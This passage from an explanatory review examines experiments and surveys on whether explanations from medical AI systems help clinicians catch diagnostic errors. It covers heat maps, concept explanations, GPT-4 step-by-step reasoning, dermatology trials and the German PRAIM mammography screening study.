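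One of the patients was a 59-year-old woman with an inflamed eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many growths in the liver. The step-by-step answer connected the long history of eye trouble with the growths elsewhere and correctly concluded that she had melanoma of the eye. The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by four alternatives with reasons for dismissing them, and did not mention melanoma.

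| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first on the list | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

The last two rows give ranges because the figures vary with whether the explanation was correct. GPT-4 never reached a wrong diagnosis by correct steps, so the step-by-step column has a single figure for wrong advice.

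Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than radiologists without AI. It scored 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 14.2, and 9.7 points higher than the list group. Radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, but only 20% to 37% when the wrong diagnosis was first on a list.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors notice and correct errors. They suggest that the list of five diagnoses does the opposite because it seems complete, so readers stop considering other possibilities. This cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was second on the list, yet most readers still chose the first.

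Radiologists who saw a short answer with hardly any justification rejected wrong diagnoses just as often as those who saw the full reasoning, at 69% to 75%. The experiment therefore shows that step-by-step reasoning is much safer than a ranked list, but its advantage over the short answer did not come from exposing mistakes better.

Part of the 7.2-point advantage came from better answers by GPT-4. Asking a language model to reason in steps tends to improve its answers, and here GPT-4 got 16 cases right instead of 15, a difference of 5% of the test. If nine in ten radiologists followed the extra right answer and none would have found it alone, that would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for the correctness of the advice and still found an advantage for the step-by-step format. But when they kept only cases in which all three formats gave the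 right answer or all three gave a wrong one, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy was then 89.6% with the short answer, 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list.

That check is weak. The percentages fit a subset of just eight cases, and accuracy this high suggests that the advice was right in nearly all of them, leaving almost no errors to catch. The comparison of wrong answers is also flawed because each format produced different mistakes. The errors in the four cases that GPT-4 still got wrong when it reasoned in steps may have been harder to spot than those in the five it got wrong in short answers. If so, an equal rate of rejection would hide a real benefit of showing the steps.

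The radiologists probably didn't check the individual steps either. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it slightly more often if the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than if it did not (90.8%). This was good for the patients, since a reader who spotted the faulty step might have rejected a correct diagnosis. But radiologists who relied on the reasoning to judge the diagnosis should have been more hesitant when it contained errors. Perhaps they mainly used the text as a reminder of which facts in the case mattered, then made up their own minds.

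The result held for generalists and for specialists reading cases in their own field. All groups found the advice about equally helpful, so asking them would not have shown which format was safest. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. As in the invented example of the 100 films, the radiologists would have scored higher by agreeing with all of its advice, even though they would have caught none of its mistakes. The version of GPT-4 dated from early 2024. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, and probably different ones, so the percentages may not apply to them.

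### A near-perfect score with heat maps

By far the best accuracy in these experiments comes from a much smaller one. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to assess 912 CT images for lung cancer, first without and then with Grad-CAM heat maps. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from roughly 30 mistakes per radiologist to one, and reading took about 25% less time.

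As in Paige's reader study, the aided reading always came second, so practice alone could have made the radiologists faster and more accurate. Adding a third reading without a map, or randomising the order of the readings, would have shown how much practice contributed. The evidence is also weaker than the number of images suggests. The model's test set also had 912 images, from only 24 patients, an average of 38 each. If the radiologists read the same set, as seems likely, recognising one patient's tumour could have corrected dozens of answers.

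The radiologists may also have inferred the model's answer from the heat map. A bright patch over a nodule suggests that the model has found cancer, and Nady and colleagues report that the model was right on more than 99% of the test images. A radiologist who took every bright patch as a sign of cancer would have scored almost perfectly without learning anything from the patch's position.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map added, but the last gain was not significant. Without the prediction-only step, the heat map would have appeared to add all six points.

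The lung cancer figures also cannot show whether heat maps help radiologists to catch errors, because the model made hardly any. It misclassified seven of 912 test images, all of them missed cancers. Those seven images could easily have come from one or two patients, and Nady and colleagues do not report separately how the radiologists judged them.

### Why the results differ

Expertise accounts for some of the disagreement. Non-specialists gained more from annotated X-rays, and students changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers. People who already have a firm opinion have less need for a reason to accept the AI's. But in the comparison of boxes and prototypes, radiologists did benefit from boxes when the AI reported low confidence, whereas the other physicians benefited only when it reported high confidence. The specialists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment also gained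 from step-by-step reasoning.

The format seems to matter more. The written explanations in Kayser and colleagues' experiment and the ranked lists in Spitzer and colleagues' both led readers to follow more wrong advice, while step-by-step reasoning did not. All three were fluent, so fluency alone cannot be the cause. The step-by-step answers mentioned the patient's history as well as the images, and their readers were radiologists with years of practice. The short written explanations described a single X-ray to people with less training. Either difference might explain the better result, and no experiment has yet tested both formats on the same readers.

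It probably also matters whether the reader can check the explanation against the image. A radiologist can compare the words "pleural effusion" with the X-ray, but a heat map contains no statement to check, and a sonographer told that one fetus resembles another has no obvious way to disprove it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports support for this idea from a task in which readers judged whether chest X-rays showed a pleural effusion. The AI was right on 18 X-rays and wrong on six. The same six came with wrong advice for every participant, so differences in how readers responded to right and wrong advice may partly reflect how hard those X-rays were to read.

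Checking an explanation against the image still has a limit, because the explanation can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lungs on one film, with explanations that the radiologists had rated highly. Readers who compared those explanations with the film would have found much of what they described, and seeing an explanation made readers more likely to agree with the wrong answer. Looking at the image could confirm the signs but not the diagnosis, as with the mass whose irregular border does not settle whether it is cancer.

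The table lists the results by type of explanation. It leaves out the lung cancer experiment, which cannot separate the effect of the heat map from the effect of the second reading.

| Explanation | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Little or no gain beyond the AI's answer | No reliable help, even when the map reveals the fault | No clear change |
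| Box on the image | More accurate than with a prototype; helps non-specialists most | As inaccurate as with a prototype, and readers agree faster | No significant change |
| Prototypes, fetal age | No significant gain (results not split by whether the AI was right) | No significant gain (not split) | Small rise |
| Short text | More agreement, even if the text is poor | Less accurate than with a heat map | No clear change |
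| Short text and heat map | Helps if the explanation is sound | More accurate than with text alone | No clear change |
| List of five diagnoses | 75% to 88% follow it | 63% to 80% follow it | Not reported; rated as helpful as other formats |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% follow it | 30% follow it, about the same as with a short answer | Not reported; rated as helpful as other formats |

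## Experiments with concept explanations

In the largest test of whether named features help people catch errors, Bogani and colleagues analysed the answers of 705 people in the UK. The participants, none of them doctors, sorted emails or photographs of sparrows online with advice from a concept bottleneck model.

Participants had one of four levels of support. The first group had no AI, and the second saw only the model's label. The third saw the label and six concepts, shown as blue boxes if the model had found them and grey boxes if it had not. The fourth could also click a box to change a concept, and the model then recomputed its label. Each person classified ten items, two of which the model had labelled wrongly, and received no feedback. Because there were only two possible answers, accuracy on the wrongly labelled items is the same as error detection.

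### Emails and sparrows

In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. People without AI were right 76% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw only the AI's label and 83% for each of the two groups that saw concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The three AI groups did not differ significantly.

When the label was wrong, people who saw concepts they could not change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. They did about as well on these emails as people without AI, so the concepts seem to have cancelled the harm done by the wrong label without making people better at judging emails. The result is fragile because it only just reached significance and each person saw only two wrong labels. If seeing concepts protects people from the model's mistakes, it should also have protected the group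 with clickable boxes, who saw the same concepts, but that group did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

In the second study, 342 people had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows after looking at three example photographs of each. The concepts were visible features such as "white throat" and "striped chest".

| Correct answers, birds | No AI | Label only | Label and concepts | Label and clickable concepts |
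|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Model wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two rows, so rounding could put them off by four or five points. Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without AI, while the label-only group did not. Much as in the invented example with 100 films, the concept groups' advantage came from accepting more right labels, and they caught no more of the model's errors than people who saw only the label.

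The two tasks therefore gave conflicting results on error detection. One possible reason is that most people know what a scam email looks like, so they can fall back on their own judgement when a list of concepts seems odd, whereas few people know enough about sparrows to do the same.

Comparisons with the no-AI bird group are also less certain than they appear. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for this study, 196 of them for failing attention checks. Of those 196, 130 were in the no-AI group, so the people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive.

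### When people correct the model

Among people who could change the concepts, accuracy on the bird photographs was 88% when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On the emails, accuracy was about the same with changes (82%) as without (83%).

About a third of the people with clickable boxes never clicked one. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the bird results, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly better than the label-only group's 79%. Error detection rose from 60% to 65%. But the exclusion probably removed the least engaged participants from this group only, since the label-only group had nothing to click. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt it explains the whole gain, since the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails.

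The difference may also be partly due to the models themselves. When the second stage of the bird model received the true features, it classified all 59 test photographs correctly, compared with 81.4% for the complete model. A wrong species label therefore almost always began with a wrong feature, which a user could in principle see and fix. The second stage of the email model was right only 93% of the time with the true concepts, barely better than the complete model's 92.3%, so even perfect corrections would seldom have fixed a wrong label.

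The bird study also had a flaw that could affect any product with concept explanations. Bogani and colleagues renamed some features to make them easier to understand. "Brown crown" in the training data became "crested head", which the instructions described as a small tuft of feathers, and a nape feature became an eyebrow feature. Someone who looked for a crest was checking for something the model had not been trained to find. Users can check a concept only if its name describes what the training labels recorded, and they cannot tell from the screen whether it does.

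Wrong concepts can also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, people who could not change the concepts became less likely to accept a correct label as the number of wrong features beside it rose from none to two. People who could change them showed no such decline, and the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant. Perhaps they corrected the features, saw that the label stayed the same and accepted it. The ReCAP tests suggest that medical models could often show users a correct label beside wrong concepts.

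Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help under three conditions:

- Users are unsure of the answer themselves.
- The concepts are objective and easy to recognise.
- Users are willing to interact with the model.

These conditions may be hard to meet together in a hospital. A radiologist can easily recognise a pleural effusion, but she probably also has a firm opinion about heart failure. The conditions are also based mainly on results for overall accuracy. The only significant gain in error detection came in the email task, which fails the first two conditions because the task is familiar and its concepts are vague.

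Seeing concepts had no significant effect on overall trust in either study. But people who had changed at least one concept were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. It may be reasonable for people to lose some trust in a model just after finding mistakes in its work.

### Twelve clinicians with correctable concepts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested letting twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology correct a model's concepts. Each participant looked at ten photographs and distinguished melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave its answer along with 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and the clinicians could change each concept's value with a slider. Half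 of them also saw heat maps. The model was right on 70% of the images.

Seven clinicians made 93 changes with the sliders. About half were clear corrections. In the others, the clinicians moved a slider part of the way or moved the same one several times, apparently to see how the model's answer would change. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the answer.

Clinicians agreed with the model's original answer 82% of the time when they changed no concepts and 66% of the time when they changed some. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts brought clinicians' trust closer to the model's accuracy of 70%, and that those who changed none trusted it too much. The percentages appear to be based on individual image readings, 88 without changes and 32 with them, so the same clinician can contribute to both.

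This conclusion has two weaknesses. First, a clinician who agrees with a model 70% of the time may be accepting some of its errors and rejecting some of its correct answers, so an agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy doesn't show that trust is well placed. Second, disagreement may lead to corrections as well as follow from them, because a clinician who already thinks the model has mistaken a keratosis for a melanoma has a reason to open the concept list and change it.

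The final diagnoses give little sign of a benefit. Clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and those who did not were right 78.0% of the time. One group had seven people and the other had five, so these figures are compatible with a true difference of ten points in either direction. The corrections tended to make the model's concept list more accurate but did not generally improve its answers. Corrections had improved Koh's knee model, but those came from the dataset, not from users.

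Furby and colleagues don't report how often the clinicians rejected wrong answers, but their totals allow an estimate. If the model was wrong on the same three images for everyone, the clinicians saw 36 wrong answers and 84 right ones. To reach the published accuracy and agreement, they must have accepted roughly nine in ten of the right answers and rejected about half of the wrong ones. All of the clinicians saw concepts, so the study can't show whether they would have caught more or fewer errors without the concepts.

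A companion study with 104 people playing blackjack did include groups without explanations. Players who saw concepts agreed with the model more often and made better moves than those who saw only its suggestion. Corrections also raised agreement, whereas they had lowered it among the clinicians, but they did not significantly improve play. Bogani and colleagues point out that each group had only 13 players and that the sliders were a confusing way to change facts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten.

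### Dermatologists and melanoma

Concept explanations are less common in this field than image-based ones such as heat maps. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Of these, 17 used image-based explanations and eight used text built from concepts that dermatologists know.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that names the features behind its diagnosis in dermatologists' own terms and marks where they are, so that dermatologists don't have to guess which feature a heat map is highlighting. Dermatologists had annotated the training images with explanations of this kind.

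The 116 clinicians in the experiment (*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* gives the number) distinguished melanomas from ordinary moles. Their results differ by measure:

- **Accuracy:** the explanations brought no significant improvement over AI without them, according to a later summary by other dermatology researchers.
- **Confidence:** the clinicians were significantly more confident in their diagnoses than with ordinary AI.
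- **Trust:** they also trusted the system significantly more.

Chanda and colleagues see this as a sign that dermatologists are willing to adopt such systems, though it doesn't show that the explanations make diagnosis safer.

The follow-up did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's answer and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

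The dermatologists first saw the images with the answer alone, then saw them again with the explanations. As in Paige's reader study, seeing the images a second time could account for some of the gain, and here perhaps all of it.

### Features described by a language model

Developers no longer need a concept bottleneck model to produce a list of features, because a language model can fluently describe an "irregular border" in a photograph. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, compared such descriptions with other explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the work on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

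The descriptions look like concept explanations, but they are post hoc justifications that GPT-4V wrote after another model had chosen the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions given to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were melanomas. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten. The table shows how their accuracy changed once they had the AI's help.

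| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written description | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The formats rank in the same order in all three columns, and the one that helped most overall also lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare answer, the written description raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the description would improve overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time.

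The quality of the text did not seem to matter much. When the AI was right, poor written descriptions helped people more than poor heat maps or badly chosen comparison photographs did. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely described signs that were absent, but it often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. For one harmless but irregular mole that the AI had called a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other, and a layperson who checked would probably have agreed.

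### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of diagnosing skin diseases from photographs, with no information about the patient. They could enter up to three diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. With AI help, that rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any type of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise to resist the AI's errors.

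In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news article about the study, Zewe goes further and says that clinicians "caught AI errors". The accuracy figures can't establish that. Baseline accuracy was 11.5%, so most physicians were already wrong, and a physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would be no less accurate. A direct test would count how often physicians replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

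Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found that the students relied on the AI more. This is better evidence that expertise helps, because the task was equally hard for both groups. But their main measure of deference has a similar problem, because it counted participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Someone who rejected the AI's wrong answer and then typed another wrong diagnosis would count as deferential, so part of the difference may reflect the physicians' knowledge of skin disease.

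The MIT article also reports that clinicians did best when the AI gave its answer without an explanation. Their accuracy rose 8.1 points more than with the written description, but the difference was not significant. The descriptions clearly helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the descriptions and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows which of her diagnoses are uncertain can ask for a biopsy or a second opinion.

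Timing may also affect deference. Half of the participants committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the others saw the AI's first. Among physicians with written descriptions, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Final accuracy was about the same either way. Xu and colleagues recommend letting the clinician answer first, as Paige Prostate's instructions already require.

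### Features that people leave uncorrected

Many users leave wrong concepts unchanged, although the main argument for concept explanations is that people can check them. Participants with clickable boxes changed only 33% of the wrong concepts for birds and 22% for emails. Five of the 12 clinicians never moved a slider, and the group left the concepts unchanged in 88 of 120 readings.

Participants could notice a wrong concept without correcting it. For example, someone who saw that the model had missed a striped chest could choose the other species and move on. Bogani and colleagues had asked people to correct the concepts even when they agreed with the label, but the £5 bonus for the best performers depended only on the final answers. Participants changed 5% of the correct bird features, so they were not clicking at random. They changed 9% of the correct email concepts, which fits the vaguer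 task. Two of the researchers who labelled the emails independently agreed on 74% of the concepts at first, compared with 90% for the birds.

The bird results are harder to reconcile with the argument. A wrong species label almost always came with a wrong feature, yet people who saw the features without being able to change them caught no more errors than people who saw only the label. Evidently, being able to check an explanation isn't enough to help people catch errors. The people who used the clickable boxes did better, perhaps because clicking made them look at each feature, or because people who look carefully are more likely to click. An experiment could separate these possibilities by requiring some participants to confirm every feature before answering.

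In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system, which Chanda and colleagues interpret as greater mental effort. This fits the idea that readers often start checking because they already have doubts. If so, a concept list would help least when a reader finds a wrong answer convincing.

Naming a feature can also influence what the reader sees. Xu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "irregular border" leads people to reinterpret an ambiguous mole until it matches. Checking an image for a named feature is useful only if the reader could find that the feature is absent. This is usually possible with fluid at the base of a lung, because a radiologist may look and find a scar instead, but it is harder with an irregular border, because someone could describe almost any mole that way.

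Checking concepts also takes time. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to keep the effort manageable. The clinicians in Furby's study had 22 in a scrolling list and typically changed two or three when they changed any. A hospital that relies on staff to review such lists could test their review by planting wrong concepts and counting how many they correct. The same test would suit AIM-NASH, where a single pathologist reviews the liver features the software marked.

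## What clinicians say they want and what happens in routine use

In surveys, most clinicians say they want to understand how AI systems work. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 79% of acute-care staff agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. The margins of error imply a sample of about 60 people. The first statement is also easy to agree with, since few people would say that understanding a tool makes them trust it less. Agreeing with it doesn't show that clinicians would refuse an unexplained tool that worked well.

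Respondents are less emphatic when asked to rate how much explanations matter. Of the 103 healthcare professionals who answered the survey in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosing rare bone diseases* (2025), 51 called explainability very or extremely important, and only nine of those chose "extremely". But when asked about regulatory and ethical concerns, 69 picked interpretability, more than any other concern.

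Clinicians also ask for evidence that a tool works. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) cites a workshop in which 60% of radiologists named accuracy and reliability as major barriers to using AI. Participants in *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* (2026) thought radiologists could be persuaded by seeing models perform well and add something to the diagnosis.

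People who already use AI seem to manage without much understanding of it. In a 2022 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 140 of the 185 radiologists who had used AI for diagnosis found its results generally reliable (summarised in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 2026). *ROECSG report* (2026) found that 85% of its respondents in radiation oncology used AI. It describes a "trust-understanding gap", in which practitioners trust what works efficiently without fully understanding it. That survey recruited volunteers through a professional meeting and a mailing list, so the 85% is probably too high for the field as a whole.

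### Pathologists rate seven explanations

In *The explainability paradox* (2022), Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues asked pathologists about specific displays, using the example of a program that measures Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Pathologists stain a slide for Ki-67 and report the percentage of tumour cell nuclei that take up the stain, which indicates how fast the tumour is growing.

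The questionnaire showed seven explanations of the program's output, including heat maps, prototypes and a chart of the features that contributed most to a "positive" classification. Respondents answered four rating questions about how intelligible, informative and valuable each explanation was, according to the study's code repository, listed on ecosyste.ms as *xai-in-digital-pathology*. The 25 respondents were 12 consultants, six researchers, four trainees and three technicians, according to *Explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides from Masaryk University.

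*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 70% of respondents agreed that the explanations increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. But the respondents were rating sample explanations, some of which the researchers had mocked up with image-editing software. They were not making diagnoses, so their ratings measure how plausible and appealing the displays looked.

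*Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023), a later review to which Evans and several of his co-authors contributed, warns that ambiguous explanations can reinforce confirmation bias. A pathologist who already suspects cancer may read a vague red patch on a heat map as evidence of it. The review also notes that different heat-map techniques often give conflicting results for the same image, and that a user who doesn't know which technique produced the map may be misled.

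Plass and colleagues would prefer a display that the pathologist can correct. For Ki-67, the software would mark every nucleus it had counted, and she could click on the mistakes. Suppose it marks 200 nuclei as tumour, 50 of them positive, and reports 25%. If she removes ten positive nuclei that are not tumour cells, the result becomes 40 out of 190, or 21%. Like the grades in AIM-NASH, these marks are part of the measurement, so checking them checks the result directly.

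Swillens, Nagtegaal and colleagues (2023) surveyed and interviewed pathologists in several countries about such software and found "remarkable variation in opinions".

### Trust rises more often than safety

Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five of them, went both up and down in two, and showed no clear effect in three. The larger review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies of medical images. Of the 33 that measured trust explicitly, 24 reported an increase.

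None of the ten studies in the first review tried to work out how much trust would be appropriate. Only six of the 51 studies in the second review explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases the AI had got wrong. Two of those six found a benefit, and both used special designs, such as giving the clinician arguments for and against a diagnosis.

One experiment in the first review suggests why the two measures can differ. In it, 41 doctors and pharmacists considered AI advice on chemotherapy prescriptions, based on patient records, not images. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. The same researchers found in interviews that clinicians sometimes skipped long or irrelevant explanations, or looked to explanations for confirmation of what they already thought.

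Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. The larger review describes a test in which 27 ophthalmologists often did so after looking at six kinds of AI output. Such clinicians would appear as satisfied users in a survey about whether a heat map is clear.

### Low ratings for advice that people follow anyway

Doctors who say they are sceptical of AI may still be influenced by it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. For each participant, six pieces of advice were right and two were wrong.

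Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label. The other doctors' ratings showed no significant difference, so in this experiment the often-repeated finding that clinicians rate AI advice lower applies only to radiologists. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. Both groups' diagnoses were much worse when the advice was wrong, regardless of the label.

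| Response to the wrong advice | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis every time | 28% | 42% |
| Right diagnosis every time | 28% | 17% |

Some of these X-rays were hard, and no group read them without advice, so the top row probably includes doctors who would have been wrong anyway. Participants also saw the advice before forming their own opinion, which may have anchored them to it. Gaube and colleagues add that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists really thought.

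*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 follow-up that used the same materials with annotated X-rays, did not reproduce the low ratings. The label hardly affected the ratings, and doctors were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. One possible reason is that people forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a human's, and these participants saw only correct advice. The follow-up therefore casts doubt on the radiologists' dislike of AI advice, but it could not test whether people follow wrong advice.

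### Ten radiologists who wanted explanations

Baskerville and colleagues compared what radiologists said about explanations with what they did after seeing them. Ten UK radiologists staged lung cancers on PET-CT scans, judging how far each tumour had spread. Each radiologist had three cases, one for each type of explanation. They first staged the patient without AI help, then saw an AI recommendation, then an explanation, and could change their answer after each step. A consultant radiologist prepared the recommendations and explanations to imitate a working system, and each participant received one recommendation that had been deliberately altered.

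The radiologists said they were more likely to adopt the system with any of the three types of explanation than with none. But only one staging decision in the study changed after an explanation appeared, which shows that people can strongly favour a feature that hardly alters their decisions. This doesn't prove that the explanations were useless, because a radiologist who had already accepted a good recommendation or rejected a bad one had nothing to correct.

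The favourable ratings are weak evidence. All ten participants co-authored the paper, and some of their co-authors work for Mirada Medical, whose software displayed the scans. Participants rated usefulness from 1 (no useful information) to 5, and the statistical test compared their ratings with a baseline of 1, so any rating above 1 counted in favour of the explanations and none could count against them.

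Six radiologists liked heat maps best, and most put "high-level concepts" last. These were plots of patterns in the training data, which participants found abstract. Such plots differ greatly from a statement such as "pleural effusion present", so the ranking is weak evidence about concept explanations in the sense used here. The radiologists trusted a decision tree most because it followed their own clinical reasoning.

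*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025) found that five gastroenterologists differed in the explanations they wanted. One chose a purely concept-based display, one preferred Grad-CAM heat maps, two wanted different methods for different uses or in combination, and one wanted no explanations. The larger review, however, reports that these five preferred concept-based explanations to heat maps.

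Clinicians may not prefer the way of using AI that makes them most accurate. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight sleep specialists mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings. An AI helped them either from the start or in a check at the end, with or without information such as its confidence and the signals it had relied on. In the final check, the median score for finding the right events was about 30% better with that information than without it. Most specialists still preferred help from the start, which was quicker. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

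### What German screening radiologists saw

Evidence from patient care is scarce. The larger review found only four studies of explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. None of its 51 studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust a system or stopped reading its explanations, and the review reports a lack of data on patient outcomes. In one of the four, 46 clinicians at six hospitals tried a system that explained its assessment of fetal scans through anatomical landmarks and image quality. They too gave opinions about the display, judging the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases.

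Much more is known about how AI performs in breast screening. The largest study here is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). It covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany's national programme between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either saw something suspicious, a group of doctors decided whether to recall her for tests.

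For each examination, the radiologists could choose their usual software or a viewer with AI support from the German company Vara. The viewer gave them two kinds of help:

- **A "normal" tag:** the worklist showed this label beside examinations that the model considered highly unsuspicious.
- **A safety net:** if a radiologist found nothing suspicious in an examination that the model considered highly suspicious, an alert appeared with a suggested location. The radiologist then had to accept or reject it.

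The tag came with no reason, and the alert showed where to look without naming a feature. As with Paige's mark on a prostate slide, the location is part of the finding, and the reader sees it only after reaching her own conclusion.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women in both groups. The study was not randomised, and the radiologists used the AI viewer more often for examinations that the model classified as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, and they found almost no remaining difference in a check with a simulated placebo. Some of the paper's authors worked for Vara.

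The records of the safety net show how often an alert changed a radiologist's mind.

| Stage, among 260,739 women screened with AI support | Number |
|---|---|
| Model considered the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had found nothing, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, so they were not following them automatically. Among the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. The 204 cancers are the best field evidence here that pointing to a place on an image can help doctors catch an error, although the errors were the radiologists' own. The other reader might have found some of these cancers anyway. The study also didn't test an alert without a location,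 so the warning alone might have worked just as well.

It is harder to tell how well radiologists caught the model's errors. They sent 8,032 examinations for group discussion despite the "normal" tag, and 20 of the women examined were found to have cancer. In these 20 cases the radiologists correctly overruled the AI without any explanation from it. These figures would not include cancers they missed because they trusted the tag or wrongly rejected an alert. Such cancers would be found only later, for example when a woman developed symptoms before her next screening.

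Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have been less careful when they saw the tag, or the tagged images may have been easier to read. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without the AI viewer, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

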